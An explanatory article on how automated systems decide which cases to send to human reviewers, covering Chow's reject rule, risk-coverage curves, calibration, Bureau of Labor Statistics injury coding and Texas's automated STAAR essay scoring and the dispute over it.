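# Sending uncertain or high-impact cases from automated systems to human reviewers

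## How a system chooses which cases a person sees

Many automated systems decide most of their cases alone and pass the rest to a person, which is called deferral or escalation. Schools do this with essay marking, banks with suspected fraud, hospitals with scans, and social media companies with posts that may break their rules. People are slow and expensive, and automated systems make mistakes, but a small staff can catch many of those mistakes if the right cases reach them. Which cases to pass on depends on how likely the system is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong decision would do, and how many cases the reviewers have time for.

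The theory predates most of the systems that use it. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to classify a doubtful one. The refused characters went to a second scan or to a person. In 1970, by then at IBM, Chow described the tradeoff between errors and refusals in general form. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

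### One report, from score to route

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a modern stream of this kind for its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, which collects written accounts of how people got hurt at work. Each account needs codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the source, and the event. The Bureau trains a model on accounts that people have already coded. For the survey years 2014 to 2017, this was a logistic regression, which learned how strongly words and pairs of words were associated with each code. The Bureau switched to neural networks for 2018.

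The Bureau of Labor Statistics assigns a model's code to an employer's text if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. The model scores each possible code, and the highest score is its confidence in its answer. Suppose an employer misspells the job title "landscaper" as "lansaper" and writes that a car fell on a man. Bureau slides use both as examples of awkward text, because the model has to recognize the misspelling and distinguish a car falling on a man from a man falling on a car. If the confidence were, to use invented numbers, 0.94 for the occupation code and 0.61 for the event code, then with a threshold of 0.80 the occupation code would go straight into the data and the event code would go to a human coder.

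Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides alone, and the deferral rate is the remaining share. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, coverage for occupation codes was 26% in 2014, 77% in 2017 and an estimated 91% in 2018. Coverage for the source of the injury was zero until 2016, when it reached 14%, and was an estimated 60% in 2018. By these estimates, people still chose about one in eleven occupation codes and two in five source codes in 2018. The Bureau deliberately expanded coverage slowly, and it advised holding back a sample of cases to keep rechecking the model.

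### Drawing and reading a risk-coverage curve

Coverage does not measure how accurate a system's decisions are. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that the system decides alone. If a system receives 1,000 cases, decides 800 and gets 16 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 16/800, or 2%. The 200 deferred cases do not count toward selective risk, so a system can make that figure very low by deferring nearly everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) pointed out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a system that refuses every case trivially achieves zero risk. Coverage and selective risk therefore need to be reported together.

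A risk-coverage curve shows coverage and selective risk together for every possible threshold. It is drawn from a set of cases with known right answers, sorted by confidence. The threshold starts so high that the system decides almost nothing, then drops step by step, and the coverage and selective risk are recorded each time. Coverage is plotted along the bottom and risk up the side. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which applies the method to scientific reasoning, sweeps the threshold from 0 to 1 and reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, because someone might run a system at those levels. An older test of character-recognition systems by NIST, the US standards agency, plotted error against rejection using a single file of confidence scores for each system.

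The following table is based on Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They took a neural network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy, chose a series of target error rates, and found a threshold for each. They then measured the results on about 5,000 photographs they had set aside. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of photographs the network had misclassified among those the system accepted in the row above but rejected in the current row.

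| Target error rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate in the slice just given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% | – |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 50% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 40% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 34% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 9% |

In the bottom row, the system defers 21% of the photographs and removes roughly nine in ten errors. This is a good result, but the network was right about nearly three quarters of the photographs it deferred. The last column shows that deferring more photographs becomes less useful. The network was wrong about roughly half the photographs in the first slices, but by the end a reviewer would look at eleven photographs to find one mistake.

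With a useful score, the curve slopes so that risk falls as coverage falls. If the system deferred cases at random, the curve would be a flat line at the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation* (2026) uses that line as its baseline in a study of identifying molecules. The curve depends on the quality of the score as well as the quality of the model. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network at 60% coverage. The error rate was 10% when the score was the network's largest output, and above 20% when the score measured how much the answer varied as they switched off random parts of the network.

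Researchers often summarize a risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret this area as the average risk if coverage were picked at random. Teams don't pick coverage that way, so a team that knows it will run at 90% coverage should look at the risk at that point on the curve.

### Chow's rule

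The curve lists the options. Choosing among them takes a price for a review and a price for a mistake. Let p be the chance that the system's answer is wrong, c the cost of an error, and r the cost of a review. If the system keeps the case, the expected loss is p × c. If a person takes it and always gets it right, the loss is r. Deferring is cheaper when

p × c > r, that is, when p > r/c.

If a review costs 10 dollars and an error costs 200, a review saves money on average only when the chance of error is above 10/200, or 5%. At 5%, the expected loss from an error is 10 dollars, the same as the cost of the review.

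Chow stated the same rule in terms of confidence. His machine rejects a character when the probability of its most likely reading is below 1 − t. Chow's 1970 paper defines t as (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading). If correct readings have no cost, t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For a question with two possible answers, the rule defers cases in a middle band of probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and defers in between.

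Chow's later paper also shows that if errors as a share of all cases are plotted against the share rejected, the slope of the curve at each point is −t. A system should therefore keep deferring cases until the next slice has barely enough errors to justify a review. The last column of the table can be read this way. If a review costs 30% as much as an error, the slice with 34% errors is worth reviewing and the slice with 22% is not, so the right coverage is somewhere near 90%. If a review costs 5% as much, even the last slice is worth reviewing, and coverage should fall below 78.6%.

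All of this supposes a reviewer who never errs. Real ones do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites research that algorithms could assign all its injury codes at near or better than human accuracy, and adds that they still make plenty of errors. Let h be the chance that the reviewer gets a case wrong. A deferred case then costs r for the review plus an expected h × c for the reviewer's mistakes, and the comparison becomes

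p × c > r + h × c, that is, p > r/c + h.

If reviewers err 2% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 7%. A case with a 6% chance of error has an expected loss of 12 dollars if the system decides it. Sending it to a perfect reviewer would cost 10 dollars, so it should be sent. Sending it to a reviewer who errs 2% of the time would cost 10 dollars plus an expected loss of 4 dollars from the reviewer's errors, so the system should decide it.

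If an error costs 5,000 dollars and everything else stays the same, r/c is 10/5,000, or 0.2%, and the line is at 2.2% once the reviewer's errors are included. A higher cost of error lowers the line, so a case with a 3% chance of error stays with the system when a mistake costs 200 dollars but goes to a person when it costs 5,000.

| Cost of an error | Line with a perfect reviewer | Line if reviewers err 2% of the time |
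|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 5% | 7% |
| 5,000 dollars | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The line never drops below h, the reviewer's error rate, however high the stakes. If the system errs on a case 1% of the time and a person errs 2% of the time, the case should stay with the system, because handing it over would make an error more likely. At high stakes, the reviewer's accuracy also matters far more than the cost of the review. In the 5,000-dollar example, halving the cost of a review moves the line from 2.2% to 2.1%, while halving the reviewers' error rate moves it to 1.2%.

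The Bureau of Labor Statistics reached a version of this rule by trial. Its slides describe a test that uses the model's code above a threshold and the human code below it, scores the mixture against a gold standard of correct codes, and repeats with other thresholds to find the one with the best overall quality. The test includes the human coders' mistakes, so it accounts for h. It leaves out the cost of their time, so r is zero in the formula and a case should go to a person whenever p exceeds h.

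This approach still treats the review cost and the reviewer's error rate as the same for every case. The cost can vary, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the case, c(x). Ignoring differences in the error rate is a bigger problem, because a report too garbled for the model may well be too garbled for the coder. Learning to defer, which the work on bank fraud alerts uses, trains a rule to pass a case to a person when the person is more likely than the model to be right about it.

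### Calibration

Chow's rule compares p, the chance of error, with a ratio of real costs, so p has to match the actual error rate. A confidence score is calibrated when it meets this requirement, so that 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right. Suppose a system reports 97% confidence on a group of cases but is right on only 90% of them. The stated chance of error is 3%, which is under the 5% threshold, so the system keeps the cases. The true chance is 10%, so the firm loses an expected 20 dollars on each case to save a 10-dollar review. Experiments on high-confidence errors have examined how such gaps arise.

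A calibrated system is not necessarily useful. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a predictor that returns the average rate for everybody. If 10% of patients develop a disease, it gives each patient a 10% risk. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which patients a doctor should see, because every patient has the same score.

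A score can rank cases correctly even if its values are meaningless as probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that their method needs only a coherent ranking, so they could use raw network outputs that other researchers refuse to treat as probabilities. Squaring all the scores leaves a risk-coverage curve unchanged, but it can change the decisions made under Chow's rule, which treats the scores as probabilities.

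When the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer, because a model may be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. Chow also proved in 1970 that one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers, but this too holds only if the probabilities are right.

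### A short history of selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise. The same idea has two sets of terms for historical reasons.

Chow's 1957 paper gave each possible misreading its own weight, because mistaking a four for an asterisk might be less serious than mistaking it for a nine. It also considered how to minimize the error rate for a fixed rejection rate, which doesn't require weights. In the decades that followed, researchers worked on adding a reject option to various learning methods.

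El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the term "selective classification" in 2010 and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. They assumed noise-free data and a perfect classifier among the candidates, and asked how many cases a system could answer without ever being wrong. Their system answers only when every candidate consistent with the training data agrees. With a finite number of candidates, the share of cases it refuses shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, no such guarantee is possible in general, and for one common family of classifiers they constructed cases in which a system that must never err has to refuse everything.

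Seven years later, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks. They did not use numerical penalties because in many applications nobody can set them, and their example was the penalty for disengaging an autopilot. Instead, the user chooses a tolerable error rate. The algorithm sorts a labelled sample by confidence and searches for a threshold. At each trial, it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate from the errors seen so far. In their experiments, the true rate had at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the limit. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample.

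Franc and colleagues then showed that the different formulations lead to the same rule. Whether one fixes the cost of rejection, the tolerable error rate or the coverage (the share of cases accepted), the best strategy is to work out the expected loss of each case, accept those below a cut-off and reject those above it, with a coin toss if needed for cases exactly on it. Only the cut-off differs. With a fixed cost of rejection, the cut-off equals that cost. With a fixed coverage, it is the value that lets through the required share. With a tolerable error rate of 2%, it is usually above 2%, because the limit applies to the average of the accepted cases, and easy cases offset some harder ones.

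Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose applying Chow's threshold to language models by adding a sentence to test questions. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1−t) points, a right answer earns one, and "I don't know" scores zero. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so the expected score from answering is positive only above 90% confidence. Training a model to follow this rule has proved harder than stating it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier training methods built in one fixed attitude to risk, and that a previous attempt to state the target in the prompt did not produce different behaviour at different targets. Its method trains the model to adjust when it answers or abstains as the target changes.

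### Three ways to set the line

An organisation decides which cases go to a person in one of three ways. A probability threshold sends a person every case whose chance of error exceeds a fixed limit. A stakes rule varies that limit according to how much harm a mistake in the case would do. A percentile threshold selects a fixed share of cases, such as the 10% with the lowest confidence scores, whatever their actual chance of error.

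Six invented cases show how far they can disagree. A review costs 10 dollars and reviewers err 2% of the time.

| Case | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Probability threshold at 7% | Stakes rule | Least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 50 dollars | Person | System | Person |
| B | 8% | 200 dollars | Person | Person | Person |
| C | 6% | 200 dollars | System | System | Person |
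| D | 4% | 1,000 dollars | System | Person | System |
| E | 3% | 5,000 dollars | System | Person | System |
| F | 1% | 200 dollars | System | System | System |

If the system decided all six cases alone, the expected loss would be 226 dollars. The stakes rule lowers it to 174. The probability threshold raises it to 229 and the percentile threshold to 231, because both send case A to a reviewer, though there is little to lose in it, and leave case E to the system. Case E holds most of the money at risk, but the system is fairly confident about it.

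The example makes the stakes rule look better than it would in practice, because it assumes the losses are known. Franc and colleagues note that the losses from an error and from a rejection may be in different physical units. A missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time, for instance, are hard to put on one scale. An organisation may be able to defend only a rough grouping of cases by severity. A probability threshold doesn't require estimating the loss for each case, but it assumes that mistakes are about equally harmful throughout the stream, that the scores are calibrated, and that there are enough reviewers for however many cases cross the threshold.

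A percentile threshold assumes much less about the scores, which only need to rank the cases. The organisation knows the review workload in advance, which is useful if it has hired a fixed number of reviewers, but it gives up control over the errors that get through. *Knowing When Not to Answer* and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) both treat fixed coverage as a standard way to judge a system.

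Probability and percentile thresholds behave differently when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a firm gets 10,000 cases a day and 600 of them have a chance of error above 7%. A probability threshold at 7% and a percentile threshold that selects the 6% of cases most likely to be wrong pick the same 600. Then a new form makes the model less reliable, and 2,400 cases a day have a chance of error above 7%. The probability threshold sends all 2,400 to reviewers, and if they can handle only 600, a queue builds up, as it did for robotaxi operators in the San Francisco blackout. The percentile threshold still sends 600, so no queue forms, but 1,800 cases that would have been reviewed the week before go through without review. If the form improves and only 100 cases are above 7%, the percentile threshold still sends 600, and 500 of those reviews cost more than they save.

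The effect of a percentile cutoff depends on when staff calculate it. If they recalculate it for each day's batch, the share of cases reviewed stays the same. If they calculate it once from last year's cases and keep that score as the cutoff, the share changes as the cases change. The cutoff is then effectively a probability threshold, set without anyone choosing the probability.

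## Texas school essays: low-confidence scores go to human graders

Texas uses a percentile threshold to choose which written answers on its school tests a person will read. Students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade through high school, and the results feed into an A-to-F grade for every school and district. The Texas Tribune reported in spring 2024 that, after a 2023 redesign, the tests had six to seven times as many questions that students answer in their own words. In December 2023, the Texas Education Agency began scoring those answers by computer and sending about a quarter of them to human graders.

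The most detailed account of this process is the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which covers 9,690,388 answers from that spring's reading and writing tests. About two thirds were short answers worth one or two points, and the rest were essays. Cambium Assessment, which supplies the scoring engine, did the analysis, so the report's favourable evaluation of the engine comes from its vendor.

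### The route of one essay

Each reader gives an essay up to three points for its ideas and up to two for conventions such as spelling and grammar. When people score an essay, two read it and the state adds their scores, for a maximum of ten. The engine copies this with two models, one trained on first readers' scores and the other on second readers'. Each model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the engine combines the probabilities to find the most likely total.

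Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model scoring conventions gives a 10% probability to a score of zero, 60% to one and 30% to two, and the other gives 20%, 50% and 30%. A total of two can arise as 0+2, 1+1 or 2+0, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 39%. The engine gives the essay two points, although a total of three is nearly as likely, at 33%.

Four checks, applied in a fixed order, then determine whether that score stands. The first is a set of rules that give an essay zero, without a person reading it, if it is blank, has eight words or fewer, contains only a refusal such as "I don't know", repeats the same text, copies 80% of its text from the passage or the question, or is longer than 30 characters and mainly in Spanish. (People score all of the separate Spanish-language test.) These rules gave zero to 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of third-grade essays.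 *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (Texas Education Agency, 2023) had described a system in which answers flagged with codes for such problems went to human scorers, but by spring 2024, six of the engine's nine codes resulted in an automatic zero.

Next, the system picks about 10% of the remaining answers at random and sends them to people, who score them without seeing the engine's score. The agency uses this sample to monitor the engine. The system draws the sample after applying the rules, so the sample never includes answers that were assigned a zero by those rules.

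The remaining three codes send odd answers to expert scorers. One code flags answers full of words missing from the engine's training sample. Another flags essays with an unusual score, for instance when the two models' scores are more than a point apart. The third flags answers that a statistical model predicts a human would have called unscorable. Experts read about 65,000 answers with unfamiliar words and gave zero to at least 97% of them on every question. These reviews changed very little, and the vendor suggests they may be unnecessary. The roughly 30,000 essays with unusual scores were a better use of experts' time, because the experts gave them marks ranging from zero to full.

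Finally, any answer the engine scores with confidence below the 10th percentile goes to a human grader. Whenever an answer goes to a person, for this or any other reason, the human score replaces the engine's.

| What happened to the answer | Short answers | Essays | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero by rule, no person | 1.8% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Odd answer, sent to an expert | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
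| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| All sent to people | 27.8% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

### How the confidence model works

The confidence score comes from a separate model that predicts whether the engine's score will match the human one. To build it, Cambium took answers that people had scored and that it had kept out of the engine's training. It marked each answer 1 if the engine and the final human score matched and 0 if they did not, then fitted a probit regression. This method combines several inputs, each with its own weight, into a single number z, and uses the normal curve to turn z into a probability:

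P(match) = Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. A z of 0 means a 50% chance of a match, 0.3 means 62% and 1.3 means 90%. The inputs are patterns in the scoring models' outputs. In the invented essay above, the near tie between two and three points would plausibly lower z. The agency says low-confidence answers often lie on the border between two scores. For essays, Cambium fits one confidence model for ideas and another for conventions, puts both outputs on the same scale and adds them.

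Cambium then converts the results to percentiles, using the same held-out answers, and doesn't use the probabilities after that. The cutoff is the 10th percentile whether the engine's scores on a question nearly always match human scores or often differ from them.

One such cut should flag about 10% of answers, but the low-confidence share was 16.4% because Cambium scored every answer with two versions of the engine and sent it to a person if either version flagged it. Cambium trained the first version on answers from field tests in 2022 and 2023. A few days after testing closed in April 2024, it retrained the engine on live answers from the random sample that people had already scored, then rescored everything. The combined share could have ranged from about 10%, if both versions flagged the same answers, to about 20%, if they flagged entirely different ones.

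The share exceeded that limit on two questions, at 21.1% for a sixth-grade short answer and 24.3% for the seventh-grade essay. At least one version must therefore have flagged more than a tenth of the live answers. This can happen when the answers that set the percentiles are easier to score than the live ones. Cambium says the data it received for retraining consisted mainly of answers on which two human readers had agreed, which may partly explain the excess. Some of the samples were also small. The held-out set for the tenth-grade essay had 376 essays, so the 10th percentile depended on about 38 of them.

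### What the threshold catches

Cambium judges the engine partly by exact agreement, the share of answers on which two scores are identical. These are the averages for short answers:

| Sample | Engine and human agree | Two humans agree |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low confidence | 72.5% | 78.9% |

In the random sample, the engine matched the human score slightly more often than a second human did. Among low-confidence answers, the second human matched it more often. The confidence model therefore identified answers on which people agree with each other more often than the engine agrees with them. The comparison slightly favors the engine, because its scores are compared with final scores, after an expert has settled disagreements between readers, while the human agreement rates are based on two readers' scores before the expert's review.

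By a rough estimate from these figures, the engine and a human would disagree on about 129 of every 1,000 short answers. The threshold would send 163 of the 1,000 to human graders, and about 45 of those (27.5%) would be disagreements. That is about 35% of all the disagreements, and roughly twice the 21 or so that 163 randomly chosen answers would include. About 84 of the other 837 answers (10%) would still be disagreements.

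This calculation uses averages that give all 16 short-answer questions equal weight. Weighting them by their number of answers gives 37%. The 16.3% also leaves out low-confidence answers that had already gone to a person in the random sample, and including those would raise the estimate to around 40%. By any of these estimates, most disagreements fall outside the low-confidence group, and a person sees them only if they are in the random sample or carry one of the codes for odd answers.

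When the engine and a person disagree, the engine isn't necessarily wrong. The same calculation on the human column shows that two people would disagree on about 14% of the 837 answers above the threshold, compared with 10% for the engine and a person. If scores are judged by agreement with human readers, there is little reason to send those answers to another person. The reviewer's error rate on these answers, which is the floor in Chow's rule, seems to be at least as high as the engine's.

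Comparing the engine's scores with human scores can't reveal mistakes the engine learned from people. It also reveals little about rare answers that the engine misjudges with high confidence. Kevin Brown, who heads an association of Texas school administrators, worried in 2024 that computers would not reward originality as human graders had. If he is right, the confidence score would help only with original essays that the engine also scores with low confidence.

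The effect of a percentile cut also varies by question, which the averages don't show. On a one-point ninth-grade question, the system flagged 75,321 answers for low confidence, yet the engine agreed with people on 95.1% of them, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. On a two-point fourth-grade reading question, the engine and people disagreed on 28% of the random sample and, by the same calculation, on about 24% of the answers the system did not flag. A probability threshold would have moved much of the review work from the first question to the second, but that might not have helped much, because two human readers disagreed on 32% of the fourth-grade answers.

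The flags are more clearly useful for essays. On the tenth-grade essay, the engine matched the human score for conventions on 59% of the random sample but only 27% of the low-confidence essays. The two scores differed by two points or more on 12% of the random sample and 30% of the low-confidence essays.

### Why a quarter

The Texas Education Agency committed in advance to sending at least 25% of answers to human graders, and staff adjust the confidence threshold to reach that share. The agency's evaluation discusses dropping the flags from the original version of the engine, since the retrained version produces the final scores. That would send fewer answers to human graders, so the evaluation proposes making up the difference by raising the threshold or enlarging the random sample.

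Cost and time explain why the agency wanted a fixed share. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals, in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), put the number of written answers across all the 2024 tests at about 15.8 million. State law requires the agency to report results within 21 days, which would mean scoring about 750,000 answers a day. The agency estimated that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, or about $1.30 to $1.70 for each of the roughly 12 million answers that stayed with the engine.

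Reports differ on how many human scorers the state cut. An agency official told The Texas Tribune in 2024 that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle, citing an agency representative in 2026, reported a cut of almost 10,000 scorers from about 15,000 and a net saving of $9.8 million. Both imply a reduction of about two thirds.

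None of these quantities measures the harm of a wrong score, which Chow's rule would require. The target also covers both checking doubtful answers and scoring a random sample, which made up about a third of the answers that people scored. The random sample does little to find doubtful answers, but its scores are used to retrain the engine and estimate how often it disagrees with people. They are also needed to work out what the confidence threshold misses.

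### Zeros, rescores and the lawsuit

Complaints began with the first tests that the engine scored, in December 2023. Lori Rapp, the superintendent in Lewisville, near Dallas, reported a "drastic increase" in zeros on written answers, and zeros also rose statewide. The agency gave two explanations other than the engine. Students got a zero on the old test only for a blank answer, while on the redesigned test they could also get one for an answer without coherent structure or evidence. In addition, most students who test in December are retaking an exam they did badly on.

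The spring 2024 data partly support the agency. On all eight essays in the random sample, the engine gave zero for ideas less often than human readers did. In fifth grade, the engine gave zeros to 38% of essays and people to 47%. The comparison leaves out essays that the rules had already given zero, so it supports the scoring models more than the whole system. An earlier test also supports the agency. After people had scored all the spring 2023 answers, the agency ran the engine on them for comparison. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from a regional service centre for Texas schools, reports that the engine met the criteria for use.

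The rescoring figures are harder to interpret. A district or a parent can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The state charges $50 unless the score goes up, and it does not lower scores on review. The Dallas Morning News, in *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), reported that the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and that 35% came back with higher scores. In 2024, about 43% of more than 4,600 rose. Statewide, about 28% of the roughly 21,600 tests submitted by the end of July 2025 changed. At Thomas Jefferson High School, 22 of the 59 tests submitted rose, and seven students went from failing to passing.

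The district chose which tests to send and had reason to pick those that looked too low. In spring 2024, the engine and human readers gave the same ideas score on only 49% to 59% of randomly sampled essays, depending on the grade, and their average scores were close. These figures suggest that if a person rescored a random batch of essays the engine had scored, the ideas score alone would rise on roughly a fifth to a quarter of them, and would fall on about as many if the rules allowed it. Dallas's 35% therefore does not show that the engine is biased, but it does show how much a single essay score depends on who or what assigns it. The state's school ratings do not account for that variation.

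Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% of the scores rose, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on the ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. In spring 2024, the engine and human readers had differed by two points or more on only about 7% of third-grade essays for ideas, and on about as many for conventions, so gaps of four points should have been rare. Careful choice of which tests to submit could explain part of the result, but the choices would have to have been very good.

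The agency responded that writing scores naturally vary, that districts tend to appeal tests likely to change, and that the requests included answers scored by people as well as by the engine. These points are plausible. The last matters most because the published figures do not separate answers first scored by people from those first scored by the engine. If both rose equally often, the engine would not be the cause. The agency also stressed that the tests that gained points were a tiny share of more than three million. That share tends to understate scoring errors, because nobody rescored the tests that no one paid to challenge, whereas Dallas's percentage tends to overstate them. There appears to be no public evaluation of the 2025 or 2026 scoring like the one for 2024, so the third-grade result remains unexplained.

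Five school districts, later joined by 28 more, sued in August 2024 to block the release of school ratings, arguing in part that automated scoring was unreliable. A trial court blocked the ratings, but in July 2025 the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the case. Andrew Ho of Harvard and the psychologist James Pellegrino, both members of the state's technical advisory committee, had testified in support of the scoring, and the districts had offered no expert testimony in reply. The court held that administrators' doubts about particular results could not make up for the lack of expert testimony. It also reasoned that a changed score on a rescored test shows that the engine and a person disagreed, but not which was right.

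That reasoning holds for a single answer. A lopsided pattern across many answers would be informative if the answers were chosen at random and scores could go down as well as up. The court ruled against the districts because they had not shown that the education commissioner broke the law, which does not specify whether people or machines should score the test. It did not decide whether the engine was accurate. A dissenting opinion would have let the case continue so that the districts could seek more data. Their requests included records of rescoring from 2021 to 2024, but the majority thought the requests too broad because the commissioner would have had to gather millions of scores to put the records in context.

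In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit on reading tests after content experts reviewed their answers, and that several schools' ratings rose as a result. The answers were "text entry" responses, in which a student types a word, number or phrase. As an example of a correction, the agency cited accepting "ferst" for "first". It said its scoring engine had graded none of these answers, so these later corrections have no bearing on this dispute.

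### Rescoring near a pass mark

The Texas Education Agency has since added a rule for rescoring some essays regardless of the confidence of the automated score. Its *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events* announced automatic rescoring of an essay when the student's total is within one point of the next performance level. House Bill 8, a Texas law, requires hand rescoring of this kind from the 2027–28 school year, and the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explained that the state would start early.

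The new rule escalates essays according to the stakes. A one-point mistake matters much more to a student who is one point short of passing than to one in the middle of a band, but the 10th-percentile cut treats them alike. Under the rule, the student who is one point short gets another reading even if the engine's confidence is high, and the family doesn't have to risk 50 dollars. However, the rule covers only students just short of the next level, so it usually misses those who barely passed because the engine scored an essay too generously.

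## Experiments on errors made with high confidence

A confidence threshold catches a mistake only if the system had low confidence in that answer. By the estimates above, the low-confidence flags in Texas missed most of the short answers on which the engine and a human grader would have disagreed.

A confident error is a wrong decision with a high confidence score. A threshold based only on that score can't separate a wrong answer at 97% from a right answer at 97%. Raising the cutoff to 98% would send both to a reviewer, and errors at 99% would still pass without review.

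Some confident errors are unavoidable. A perfectly calibrated system is wrong on 1% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, so a firm that lets it decide a million such cases should expect about 10,000 mistakes. Further errors occur because the confidence scores are too high overall or rank cases in the wrong order.

### Wrong level and wrong order

The following ten cases are invented. The last column shows the original scores lowered to match how often the system is right, with the cases still in the same order.

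| Case | Answer | Original confidence | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 99% | 84% |
| B | Wrong | 98% | 82% |
| C | Right | 97% | 80% |
| D | Right | 96% | 78% |
| E | Right | 95% | 76% |
| F | Right | 90% | 48% |
| G | Wrong | 88% | 44% |
| H | Right | 86% | 40% |
| I | Wrong | 84% | 36% |
| J | Wrong | 82% | 32% |

The system gets six of the ten cases right, although its average original confidence is 91.5%. Suppose a review costs 30% as much as an error. Under Chow's rule, a case then goes to a person when confidence is below 70%. With the original scores, no case goes to a person and the system makes all four errors. With the rescaled scores, cases F to J go to people. The system keeps the other five, with an average confidence of 80%, and gets four of them right.

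Rescaling does not help with case B, which stays second in the list. Only a threshold above 82% would send B to a person, and it would send nine cases out of ten. A score that swapped the positions of B and F would leave the system with five right answers for the same amount of reviewing.

Researchers measure the two faults separately. To calculate expected calibration error, they group answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If the ten cases form two groups of five, the error is 31.5 percentage points for the original scores and zero for the rescaled ones. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten cases contain 24 pairs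 of a right and a wrong answer, and the right one scores higher in 18, so AUROC is 0.75 before and after rescaling. Swapping B and F raises it to 0.92.

### Groups that abstaining leaves behind

When a score ranks cases badly, most of the resulting errors may be in one kind of case. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues at Stanford tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets in which a misleading clue usually points to the right answer. They trained ordinary models on each dataset and grouped the cases by the right answer and whether the clue was present. They defined the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

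| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Is the person blond? | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Water bird or land bird? | Water or land in the background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Is there fluid around the lung? | A medical device such as a chest drain | Rose and fell |
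| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Words such as "no" | Rose slowly |

Doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays that show fluid also show a drain. A model can score well by detecting drains, but it will then miss patients who have fluid and no drain. An article by the Stanford AI Lab describes these as the most clinically relevant patients because nobody has treated them yet. The researchers strengthened this link by choosing training X-rays so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them. Their result therefore shows how the problem can arise, but not how large it is in any hospital.

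Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold step by step and recorded each group's accuracy. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On CelebA, the worst group became less accurate, so the model was more likely to be wrong about that group's photos when its confidence was high. On the three mixed datasets, the worst group gained at most ten points before coverage fell so low that the estimates became unreliable. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

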